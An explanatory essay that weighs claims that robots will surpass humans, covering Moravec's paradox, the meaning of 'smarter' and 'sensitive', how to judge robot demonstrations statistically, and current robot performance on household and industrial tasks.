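# Will robots become smarter and more sensitive than humans? How to judge the claim and its evidence

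## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

The idea that machines will outdo the people who build them is about as old as the electronic computer. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence (AI), predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar prediction about robots. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) foresaw machines that would "learn like mammals, model their world like primates and eventually reason like humans". Their successors, with human senses and movement and superior reasoning, could replace people in every essential task. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) extended the prediction to sensitivity. His later robots would simulate the people around them, including their beliefs, feelings and preferences.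 If someone asked why there were candles on the table, the robot could honestly reply that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner.

Nobody can test that prediction as it stands. A machine that wins at chess but cannot pick up the pieces could count as more or less smart than a person, depending on what the speaker meant by "smarter". The candlelit dinner example combines several separate claims about sensitivity.

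### Moravec's paradox

Moravec was optimistic, but he also observed that computers were much better at reasoning than at handling physical objects. By 1965 they could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford University attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that programs could collect information directly from the real world. Programs that only reasoned roughly matched first-year university students in quality and speed, but even the best programs for controlling a robot needed hours to locate a few blocks and lift them off a table, and they often failed completely. Moravec rated their performance far below that of a six-month-old child. Around 1990, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the only robots available to move the pieces were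 complex and unreliable.

Engineers have often found it easier to give machines the reasoning of an adult than the perception and movement of a small child, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In 1991 Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a human at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He based the last figure on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to detect edges and motion as fast as one retina does, and scaled that up to ten trillion per second for a whole brain. By 2000 Moravec himself called this scaling a risky extrapolation and had raised his estimate for the brain tenfold.

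His explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, human beings and their ancestors had to see and move to survive, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain for that work. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are, in absolute terms, not very good at it. They don't notice how good they are at seeing and walking because everyone has the same skill.

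Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this explanation captures something important but needs correcting. A skill's age alone cannot make it hard for computers, since basic communication is also very old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that getting better at the skill must also have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction, so that selection kept improving it. He says people misjudge difficulty because they call a task hard when the best performers are far better than average, as in mathematics, and easy when nearly everyone does it equally well.

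Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also gives the evolutionary explanation, but attributes much of the gap to missing data. The web holds huge amounts of writing but almost nothing on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. To the extent that missing data is the cause, the gap should shrink as robots gather experience. Physical Intelligence is a company that trains robots on such data, so it has a stake in this explanation, though that does not make it wrong.

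The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that no one has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines (playing tic-tac-toe, measuring how bright an image is), and many are hard for both (predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts). Researchers leave out the first kind as dull and the second as hopeless, so the tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until machine performance improved sharply around 2012.

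That is a strong objection to using the paradox as a forecast. It is weaker against the historical record, in which success at reasoning problems repeatedly failed to bring success at handling blocks and chess pieces. Roboticists still see this gap, and *Physical Learning for Robotics* (Posa, 2025) describes it as Moravec's paradox. The record is reason enough to score thinking and physical skill separately.

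### The basic terms

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with a body. The international standards organisation's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) defines a robot more formally as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". Locomotion means travel, and manipulation means grasping, moving, fitting or reshaping objects. Chatbots and chess computers are not robots under either definition.

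An autonomous robot acts without a person controlling its movements during the task. Under teleoperation, a person controls the movements from a distance, as in bomb disposal or some surgery. The difference matters for evidence because a teleoperated machine relies on its operator's intelligence. ISO (2025), a draft of the vocabulary's next edition, lists a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. It also recognises a semi-autonomous mode, in which a program and a person control the movements at the same time.

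Two kinds of software come up often. A language model is an AI system that engineers train on large amounts of text, and often images, until it can answer questions, plan and write code. A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. A robot making a sandwich might use a language model to list the steps and a policy to move the knife, and it can still fail at the movements when the list is correct.

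General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve a wide range of problems that a system was not trained on. Writers on AI usually call a machine with this ability artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they disagree about how to measure the ability.

### Is "smarter" one thing?

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, thinks "smarter" is a misleading comparison because intelligence is not a single thing that one creature has more of than another. He made this case in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast such robots for that year. Winfield wrote that people have analytical intelligence, which helps with IQ tests, emotional intelligence, which matters for making decisions, and social intelligence, which lets them sense what others believe and feel. In his view, all of these depend on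 having a body and on years of growing up.

*How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (Winfield, 2017) turns the point into a diagram with four axes, one for each kind of intelligence. Morphological intelligence is what a body contributes through its shape and materials. For example, a rubber balloon full of coffee grounds can grip many kinds of objects without fingers to control, because it stiffens when a pump removes the air. Swarm intelligence arises when many simple individuals act together. Individual intelligence covers instinct and learning by trial and error, and social intelligence covers learning from others. On this diagram, neither humans nor ants are simply smarter, because humans far exceed ants in individual and social intelligence, while ants exceed humans in morphological and swarm intelligence.

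In mathematical terms he has replaced a number with a vector, a list of numbers. Any two numbers have an order. Two lists may not: a robot beats a person outright only if it does at least as well on every entry and better on at least one. To rank mixed lists somebody has to choose weights, and the choice can decide the result. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gives ten components of thinking 10% each. It draws them from a standard map of human abilities, and as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, it leaves out six sensory, motor and specialist areas on that map. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same map and measures generality as

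G = 0.5 × (average score on thinking tasks) + 0.5 × (score on sensing and moving).

A machine that got full marks for thinking but could not move at all would lose no points for its immobility on the ten-part scale, but it would get only half marks on the LAPITHS formula.

So Winfield is right that no neutral total exists, but robots, animals and people can still be compared one axis at a time, as they are in his own diagram. He admits that the positions on it are guesses, no better than guessing the IQ of a crocodile. A single task allows a firmer comparison. A tester could give a robot and a group of people the same key, lock and time limit, and count how often each opens the door. The count requires no theory of intelligence. It supports a conclusion about using keys and locks, or, with enough different tasks, about handling objects, but it doesn't settle who is smarter overall. Burnell,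 Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, take a similar approach to thinking, which they divide into ten faculties.

For robots, "smarter" is best divided into reasoning, physical skill and breadth of learning. Reasoning means working out answers and plans. Physical skill means carrying them out with a body, and locomotion and manipulation need separate scores. Gordon (2025) reports in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* that Deepak Pathak, head of the robot company Skild AI, gave a talk in which he showed his robot skipping down a sidewalk and remarked that it was interacting only with the ground. Picking up a bottle, by contrast, requires constant correction by eye. Breadth of learning is the ability to apply what was learned from one task to a quite different one. In 2014, Winfield considered this ability fundamental to human intelligence and still out of reach for robots.

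### Sensitivity and wisdom

"Sensitive" is just as ambiguous. It can mean detecting physical signals, as a microphone does when it picks up faint sounds. It can mean reading and responding to people's emotions, as a good nurse does when she notices that a patient is frightened and acts on it. It can also mean having feelings of one's own, such as the pain of a toothache.

Moravec's candlelit dinner conflates detecting, predicting and feeling. The robot's cameras detect the table, and its model of the owner predicts what will please. The claim that the robot *likes* to please its owner goes much further, because a program could choose the candles correctly without liking anything. The same problem arises with the "pain" system that Moravec imagined in 1991 for a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow. After each collision, a program lowers the weight on the movement that led to it, and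 the robot gradually learns to use its other arm. This fully describes the learning but leaves open whether the robot feels pain. Even Winfield, who set such a high bar for intelligence, conceded that a robot could be as smart as a human without being conscious. Sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, therefore needs separate evidence, and theories differ on what that evidence would be.

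The claim does not include wisdom, though people readily assume that a smarter and more sensitive robot would also be wiser. Wisdom means good judgement about what to do and when to hold back, including awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. Moravec's example of its absence is a medical diagnosis program of his day, which might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Such a program could be excellent with patients and still have no way of detecting that a problem was not medical.

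### Four strengths of the claim

People who say that robots will surpass humans may mean that it is possible in principle, that it is likely some day, that it is likely by a given date, or that it is already true. Moravec's essays contain more than one of these. He called intelligent machines a "near-term inevitability" and attached dates to the steps. On arithmetic he could say that machines had already won: in 1989 a computer calculated pi to more than a billion places, whereas William Shanks, who held the record for unaided calculation, spent several years on 707 digits and got every one after the 527th wrong. (The computer had no body, so even this was no victory for a robot.)

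Evidence for one strength of the claim does little to support the next, as a set of household chores shows. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key, and demonstrated them himself in a silver bodysuit. His performance proved that a physical body can do these things, so a machine that does them is physically possible. It was no evidence that anyone would build one. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson expected robots to get there, but only after years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, so he was right that robots would get there but wrong about how long it would take. Those 11 successes don't show that robots already match people at such chores, since Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52% on the tasks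 it tried, after extra training for each.

A robot that reliably beat people today would also show that such a robot is possible. But a missed deadline refutes only the deadline. Simon's twenty years ran out in 1985, which doesn't count against the claim that robots will surpass people "some day".

### What to look for

Every test also needs a specific group of people for comparison, because "humans" include toddlers, average adults and surgeons. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates definitions of AGI partly on how precisely they specify that group. Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* offers a good model for testing physical skill, with robots doing ordinary jobs such as taking out the trash in uncut video. The table applies to current robots, and a claim about the future would require the same observations to come true later.

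| Part of the claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The system solves problems absent from its training data more often than the comparison group, with the same time and tools | Its scores drop sharply when testers reword the problems or write new ones |
| Physical skill | An autonomous robot completes everyday tasks at least as reliably and quickly as people, with every trial counted | It fails often at chores most adults manage, or succeeds only with a person at the controls |
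| Breadth of learning | With no more practice than a person needs, the robot handles new tasks, objects and places | Each new task requires its own large set of data and another round of training |
| Detecting signals | The robot picks up fainter or more varied signals than people do in the same conditions, and can act on them | People notice things in those conditions that the robot misses |
| Responding to emotions | Its readings agree with what people say they feel, and they judge its responses more helpful than a person's | It works on actors' posed faces and fails with ordinary people, or its responses leave them worse off |
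| Having feelings | Researchers find features inside the machine that well-supported theories link to experience | Those features are missing; talk of feelings that the machine learned from human text proves nothing either way |
| Wisdom (often assumed, not part of the claim) | In situations nobody rehearsed, the robot stops, asks or refuses when it should, and its confidence matches its accuracy | It acts with full confidence outside its competence, as with the antibiotic for the bicycle |

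## How to read a robot demonstration or trial

Most people see robots in videos, and usually the company that built the robot also made the video. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated robots on 14 tasks for the research institute Epoch AI, and they warn that a task can look solved in a demonstration and still be brittle in deployment. Eight questions catch most of the ways in which a demonstration or trial can mislead:

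1. Was the robot autonomous?
2. Did anyone edit the video or speed it up?
3. How many trials did the team run, and who chose them?
4. What counted as success, and did partial progress earn credit?
5. How fast was the robot?
6. Which people did the testers compare it with?
7. Had the robot trained on this object, in this place?
8. Who measured the result?

The order of the questions matters. If a person was steering the robot, for example, the success rate partly measures that person's skill, and a reader can learn little about the robot's own skill from the remaining answers.

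### Autonomy and editing

In October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at the launch of the company's Cybercab. Elon Musk told the guests that Optimus was "not a canned video" and "not walled off". The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) considers it "pretty clear" that people controlled those robots remotely. According to the newsletter, the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software was not, so Tesla apparently hired operators. This is an outside judgement, so teleoperation is probable but not proven. Musk's remarks are compatible with it, since somebody in another room can control a live, unfenced robot. Misleading demonstrations are often like this, in that every statement about the robot may be true but nobody claims that it acted autonomously.

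The same problem affects sports results. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in 2025, people remotely controlled most of the robots, according to Open's *The Robot Olympics* (2026), which reports far more autonomous robots at the 2026 event. All About Industries reports that the fastest robot in the 2025 100-metre sprint was remotely controlled, but the gold medal went to a slower, autonomous robot, Tiangong Ultra, because the organisers adjusted the times. The fastest time therefore doesn't show how fast a robot ran without human control.

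Help can also be partial. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. A business that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models still has a "remote intervention team". People may also do the hard parts off camera or beside the robot. Rivière and Denain describe a cooking robot whose ingredients people had already peeled and cut, and a furniture-assembling robot that positioned the planks while a person put in all the screws. A careful report therefore gives the number of interventions and lists what people did before and during the run.

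Editing is easier to catch. A cut can hide a failed grasp or somebody putting the sock back within reach. An object that suddenly changes position is a sign of a cut. If a video has been sped up, anything the robot doesn't control, such as falling water or people walking past, will move too fast. Bedroom-tidying videos often run at up to ten times the real speed. Skild AI varied the speed within a video of a robot putting earphones into their case, so Rivière and Denain could say only that the robot appeared at least three times slower than a person. They single out an hour-long uncut video of a humanoid sorting packages, made by the robot company Figure, because most demonstrations are short and heavily edited.

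### How many trials?

An uncut video at normal speed still leaves out the takes that came before it. If a robot succeeds at a task one time in ten and the team films twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The successful take will look just like one from a robot that never fails. The clip proves that the robot can do the task, but to learn how often it succeeds, the team has to fix the number of trials in advance and count all of them.

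A percentage reported without the number of trials is a warning sign, and so is the phrase "up to". It also matters who chose the trials, because a team that picks and lays out the shirts for its own test can unintentionally favour the ones its robot handles well.

Even an honest count leaves a range of plausible success rates. Statisticians usually give a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 sets of trials. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of trials and for rates near 0% or 100%. For s successes in n trials, with p = s/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

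[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

When every trial succeeds, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + z²). For ten successes in ten trials, this is 10/13.84, so the interval runs from about 72% to 100%. A robot that fails more than a quarter of the time could therefore still get a perfect score in ten trials. With 61 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 51% to 70%, which is still nearly 20 percentage points wide.

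Small trials are especially poor for comparing two robots. If an old model succeeds 7 times in 10 and its replacement 9 times in 10, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 40% to 89% and 60% to 98%. The new model may well be better, but two equally good robots could easily get these scores by luck.

Showing that a robot is highly reliable takes many trials. If its true failure rate is f, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 trials without a failure, the robot could still fail about one time in ten. To show 99.9% reliability, or one failure in a thousand, with 95% confidence, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the robot fails once, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total.

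Few household demonstrations come near these numbers. In one of the longest runs that Rivière and Denain describe, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention and a success rate of 99.4%. That implies about five failures. The Wilson interval is roughly 98.6% to 99.7%, so the result is impressive but still falls short of 99.9%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situation the reader cares about. Hundreds of attempts at folding napkins in one run are good evidence about folding napkins in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence about folding shirts, even if the interval is narrow.

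### What counted as success?

"Waters plants" could describe a robot that gives each pot the right amount, or one like the humanoid that Rivière and Denain saw pouring water onto leaves and the floor. The starting position also matters. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an "easy" version of the task and 40% on a "messy" one, so a headline could accurately report either number. Readers should look for a standard that the testers wrote down beforehand, and be suspicious when the reported figure measures something other than what they want to know. For example, a bed-making robot with "78% instruction accuracy" has not necessarily made 78% of the beds.

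Partial credit causes a similar confusion. Physical Intelligence reports a 52% average success rate on Holson's challenges, but an average "task progress" of 72%. For comparison, the company also trained a standard vision-language model that had learned from images and text but not from the company's large collection of robot data. That model scored 9% on task progress and completed none of the tasks. Partial credit helps engineers tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but someone who needs the task finished needs to know the success rate.

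### Why long tasks fail

A robot's success rate on a whole chore can be much lower than its success rate on any single step. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the robot completes all k steps with probability qᵏ. With a 95% success rate on each step, it finishes a twenty-step chore only about 36% of the time. With 99%, it finishes about 82% of the time. To finish nine times in ten, it needs a success rate of about 99.5% on every step.

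Figure says one of its humanoids performed 61 actions in a single four-minute autonomous run, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. If each action had a 95% chance of success, such a run would succeed about 4% of the time, and at 99% it would succeed about 54% of the time. The completed run is therefore some evidence that each action is reliable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many runs were attempted.

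The formula can give an estimate that is too high or too low, because real steps are rarely independent. The most important exception is a robot that detects and corrects its own errors. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the robot catches every failure and tries once more with the same chance. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all twenty succeed about 95% of the time instead of 36%. If the robot catches only half of its failures, the figure is about 59%. Detecting mistakes can therefore raise the success rate more than a modest improvement in skill. Skild AI's robot repositioned misaligned earphones, and Figure's package sorter sometimes struggled but recovered. Some errors can't be corrected, however, and Rivière and Denain point out that time limits in cooking can have this effect.

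Failures can also cluster in the same run. If bad lighting ruins every step in one run out of twenty and nothing goes wrong in the others, each step has a 95% success rate and so does the whole chore. But a chore can succeed less often than its step rates suggest when a small error makes the next step harder, as when a robot picks up a knife at a bad angle and then has to spread with it. Engineers who test each step from a tidy starting position will miss this and overestimate how often the whole chore succeeds. The safest approach is to test the chore from start to finish.

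### Speed and the human baseline

Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though some tasks fall outside that range. One robot took 2.5 times as long as a person to make a sandwich, while folding an inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long as it takes a person. When a demonstration doesn't report times, or its video plays at variable speed, the robot was often slow.

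Slowness matters less in some jobs than in others. A robot that folds laundry while its owner is out can take all afternoon, but catching a falling cup requires speed. Working longer hours can make up for some slowness. In a 20-hour day, a robot 2.5 times slower than a person does as much as a person does in eight hours, and one five times slower does half as much. Failures reduce a robot's output further.

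A robot's speed or success rate needs a human figure for comparison, but many reports leave out how often people fail. People probably hardly ever fail at most chores, but some are harder. Holson, who performs his own challenges to set the standard, says he can slide a sunny-side-up egg onto a plate without breaking it only two times in three. A robot with a 65% success rate would be about as good as he is at this task, though the same rate would be dreadful for opening doors. A claim of "human-level" performance should therefore describe the people used for comparison, their practice and their tools.

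A second useful baseline is a person operating the same robot by remote control. If the operator fails too, the robot's hands or arms may be the problem. If the operator succeeds where the autonomous robot fails, the hardware is adequate and the software is more likely the problem. A teleoperated demonstration can therefore be good evidence about a robot's body even when it provides no evidence of intelligence.

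### Training and the tester

A video of a robot opening a door with a key looks the same whether the robot has learned to use keys or has only learned one movement that opens that lock. Signs of narrow training include a single object in every clip, a spotless, unchanging background, and movements that don't depend on looking. In Physical Intelligence's key demonstrations, Rivière and Denain saw the robot turn the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to them that it had trained on those particular locks. They advise readers not to assume that a skill carries over to new objects and places unless the team explicitly tests them.

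People make this assumption easily because it usually holds for other people. Someone who can open one front door can nearly always open another. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us into thinking" it has a human's general competence.

Many published success rates come from a company that built the robot or uses it. The battery maker CATL, for instance, claims 99% reliability and human speed for the humanoids that plug connectors into its battery packs. Such figures may be correct, but the company chose the conditions and decided whether to publish. Outside tests are more informative when the testers choose tasks that the developer didn't prepare for. For example, in *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, Penn PAL Lab ran a model released publicly by Physical Intelligence on the lab's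 own robot arm, in a workspace new to the model, and gave it instructions such as folding a newspaper. The researchers were "largely impressed", which is stronger evidence than the same words from the company would be.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson answers some of these questions unusually well. His rules require a general-purpose robot running autonomously, in a video with no cuts or speeding up. The robot may take up to ten times as long as he did. He also fixed many of the details a team might otherwise choose in its own favour. For example, the window needs three good sprays and must end up without streaks, the paper towels start on the roll, and the peanut butter jar starts and ends closed.

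The tasks come in five groups (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs), each with a bronze, silver and gold medal. Holson picked tasks that would be too hard for the methods of the time, in which a person guides a robot through a short task hundreds of times and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Those robots had no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and, he guessed, a precision of one to three centimetres.

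Physical Intelligence responded in December 2025, about three and a half months later, with robots that had simple pincer grippers and relied on cameras. It demonstrated ten of the fifteen tasks, including going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. The robot also peeled an orange, but the company doesn't count this because using a tool broke the rules. Scientific American's total of 11 presumably includes the orange. IHMC Robotics won one of the remaining bronze medals for a round-knob door task, which took 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics won another for rolling matched socks.

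An outsider chose the tasks to be difficult, so the company could not set tasks that suited its robot, though it could still choose which ones to attempt. It skipped hanging a dress shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. For the key task, its robot picked the key up from a table, although Holson had wanted the key dropped into the robot's hand. In January 2026 Holson listed the one-handed version of the key task as still unclaimed, along with hanging the dress shirt, peeling an orange without a tool and opening one of the doors.

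The contest is much less informative about reliability, because one success wins a medal however many failures came before it. To its credit, Physical Intelligence published the 52% average, but the text of its announcement doesn't say how many trials it rests on. Five successes in ten trials of a single task would give an interval of about 24% to 76%. The average also hides differences between tasks. The robot might manage every task about half the time, or it might nearly always wipe the counter and hardly ever use the key. The company says it didn't do everything possible to raise the rate, so 52% is a poor guide to the best its methods could achieve, even in 2025.

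The robot was also slow, taking four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks, according to Understanding AI. Failures add to that time. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, a robot that takes five times as long as a person and succeeds 52% of the time needs nearly ten times as long for each finished job, not counting the time someone spends putting everything back.

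The training was specific to each task. Most tasks took under nine hours of new data, and turning a sock inside out took about eight hours, or 176 successful examples. That is little for a robot but a lot for a person, who can usually turn an unfamiliar sock inside out on the first try. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Separate tests are needed to show how far such skills carry over.

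Together, these answers make the result strong evidence about the pace of progress. Holson admits he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. But the result is weak evidence that robots match people at chores, because a person who failed at half of these jobs after hours of practice on each would need help at home.

In January 2026 Holson published a second list of fifteen tasks, including catching a thrown egg, making a bed, hammering in a nail, sorting a poker hand and putting a cover on a duvet (for which a robot may take 46 minutes). Readers had complained that the cleaning robots were merely waving a sponge about, so one task is now to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. Holson still forbids cuts in the video, but he gave up on banning sped-up footage, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to post anything else.

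More than seven months later, Understanding AI reported no announced solution to any task on the new list, with the caveat "as far as I can tell". A missing announcement is weaker evidence than a failed trial, since companies may be working on other things or keeping their failures private. There is some direct evidence on the nail task. Humanoids broke sprint records at the Beijing games in August 2026 but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026).

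## How robots compare with people at physical work

Some robots now outrun the world's fastest sprinters, and others sort parcels at close to human speed. But when Rivière and Denain surveyed the field in February 2026, no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen, and only specialised cooking machines had cooked a plate of pasta. A fair comparison with people therefore has to go task by task.

### Fourteen tasks on one scale

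For each of their 14 tasks, Rivière and Denain looked for the autonomous robot that did it best, whatever its shape. They then gave the task one of five ratings:

- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
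- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or a limited role.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially and meet the field's standards for safety and quality.

The table gives their ratings for eleven of the tasks. Many of the reliability and speed figures come from the companies that built the robots.

| Task | Rating, February 2026 | Reliability | Speed compared with a person |
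|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99%, possibly 99.9%, according to roboticists | Close to human; faster at unloading heavy boxes |
| Inspecting and surveying underwater | Production deployment | Probably well above 99%, inferred from years of commercial use | No direct comparison; about 1.5 knots |
| Delivering food | Pilot deployment | High, though wheeled robots occasionally get stuck | Wheeled robots travel at about 7 km/h |
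| Taking a person through a large building | Pilot deployment | Not measured directly | Slow; at least 5 times slower at using elevators |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% (Figure's claim) | About 4 times slower |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans (Physical Intelligence's figures) | About 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 times on jeans |
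| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | No overall rate; often fails on the first try | Slow |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No rate for the whole job | Dishwasher loading about 40% slower; some robots at least 4 times slower |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No rate for the whole job | About 10 times slower |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich |
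| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No robot has done the whole job | Not given |

The other three tasks were connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects such as keys, and watering plants. Robots showed significant limits in the lab on all three. Robots had therefore reached real-world deployment in only four of the 14 tasks, and three of those four consist mainly of travelling.

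These ratings measure how close robots are to doing useful work, not how well they compare with people. Hospital delivery robots that move at under 3 km/h are slower than a person walking, but hospitals find them useful enough to run. A robot that takes 2.5 times as long as a person to make a sandwich is much closer to human speed, but it cannot make dinner.

The tasks also set different standards. To pass the cooking test, a robot would have to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. The underwater test requires no manipulation. These definitions explain part of the gap between the two ratings, and Rivière and Denain acknowledge that the standard for cooking is higher than the one for furniture assembly. But an easier definition wouldn't change the cooking rating much, because robots had not attempted many basic cooking skills.

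In several household tasks, different robots could do different parts of the job, but none could do all of it. Figure's humanoid loaded plates, bowls and glasses into a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, but didn't handle forks or knives. Physical Intelligence's robots wiped counters and put utensils away. Tesla's Optimus dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin, and a one-armed robot from Loki Robotics carried one out of a building by elevator, but neither took the bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut. A person taking out the trash does all of these things without thinking of them as separate skills.

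### Crossing a room and grasping a glass

Rivière and Denain find that autonomous robots work where the environment is controlled or the task tolerates errors, and struggle elsewhere. Their example of an error-tolerant task is crossing a room, where a robot can be 10 centimetres off course and still arrive. A robot that is 10 centimetres off when it reaches for a glass will miss it or knock it over.

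A robot can look almost perfect at one task and unreliable at another that allows less room for error, even if its accuracy is the same in both. Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide goes through a doorway 80 centimetres wide, then reaches for a glass 7 centimetres across with a gripper that opens to 8.5 centimetres. The robot has 15 centimetres to spare on each side in the doorway, but the gripper has only 0.75 centimetres on each side of the glass. If the robot's sideways errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one centimetre, it will practically never hit the door frame, but the gripper will fit around the glass only about 55% of the time. Halving the standard deviation raises that to about 87%.

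Reaching the right position is only the start of the job. If two fingers press on opposite sides of the glass, each with force F, they can lift it without slipping only if

2μF ≥ mg,

where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and glass, m is the mass of the glass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram glass with μ = 0.5 needs about 3 newtons from each finger. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs more than 7. Too much force could break a thin glass, and a camera cannot measure friction directly. A robot crossing a room has no such forces to balance against an object in its hand. Rivière and Denain add that skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably in navigation than in manipulation.

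A moving robot also has time to correct its mistakes. If it drifts to the left, it can look again and steer to the right. A gripper that has tipped over a full glass can't undo the spill. This difference may help explain why laundry has a better rating than cooking, since a robot can refold a badly folded towel but can't fix burnt food.

The contrast appears even when the robot and its control software stay the same. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a simulated test in which all nine language models scored full marks for steering a virtual humanoid through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine.

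Robots do well at warehouse picking, even though it requires grasping, because companies can control the surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed robot arm that picks goods from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles rigid things such as books and bottles, and adjusts its grip for fragile ones such as a bag of Skittles. It performs each operation at close to a person's speed and doesn't take breaks. But it works in an area without people, its hardware allows only limited movements, and it needs a person's help in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. The table's figure of over 99% comes from interviews about warehouse robots of this kind, not from a published count of Vulcan's successes and failures.

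Controlling a robot's surroundings often means changing the building. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives BMW's account of a ten-month pilot in 2025 at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A humanoid robot made by Figure moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 operating hours, an average of about 72 an hour. BMW also put up extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage. Homeowners are unlikely to make similar changes for a robot that does household chores.

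Self-driving cars fit the pattern less neatly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls them a notable exception to the rule that robots struggle in unstructured environments. Companies keep some control by choosing where their cars operate, but they can't control everything that happens on a city street, and a crash can do serious harm. The pattern holds better if "forgiving" refers to how precise each movement must be, rather than to the harm a serious mistake can cause. A car that is 10 centimetres off its line usually stays in its lane, and it normally doesn't need to touch anything except the road.

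### What has changed since February

The biggest reported change is in parcel sorting. In the hour-long video behind the February rating, Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker. The company has since held a ten-hour contest between a robot and one of its interns. AI CERTs reports that the intern sorted 12,924 packages, averaging 2.79 seconds each, and the robot sorted 12,732, averaging about 2.83 seconds.

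If those figures are right, the robot is nearly as fast as a person at this job. But the result comes from a company contest against one person, and AI CERTs notes that sceptics want independent validation. The package count also doesn't measure errors. A parcel placed with its barcode facing the wrong way takes no longer to move than one placed correctly, but someone has to fix it later. The contest is good reason to doubt that "four times slower" still describes the best robots, but it doesn't show that they can replace experienced sorters.

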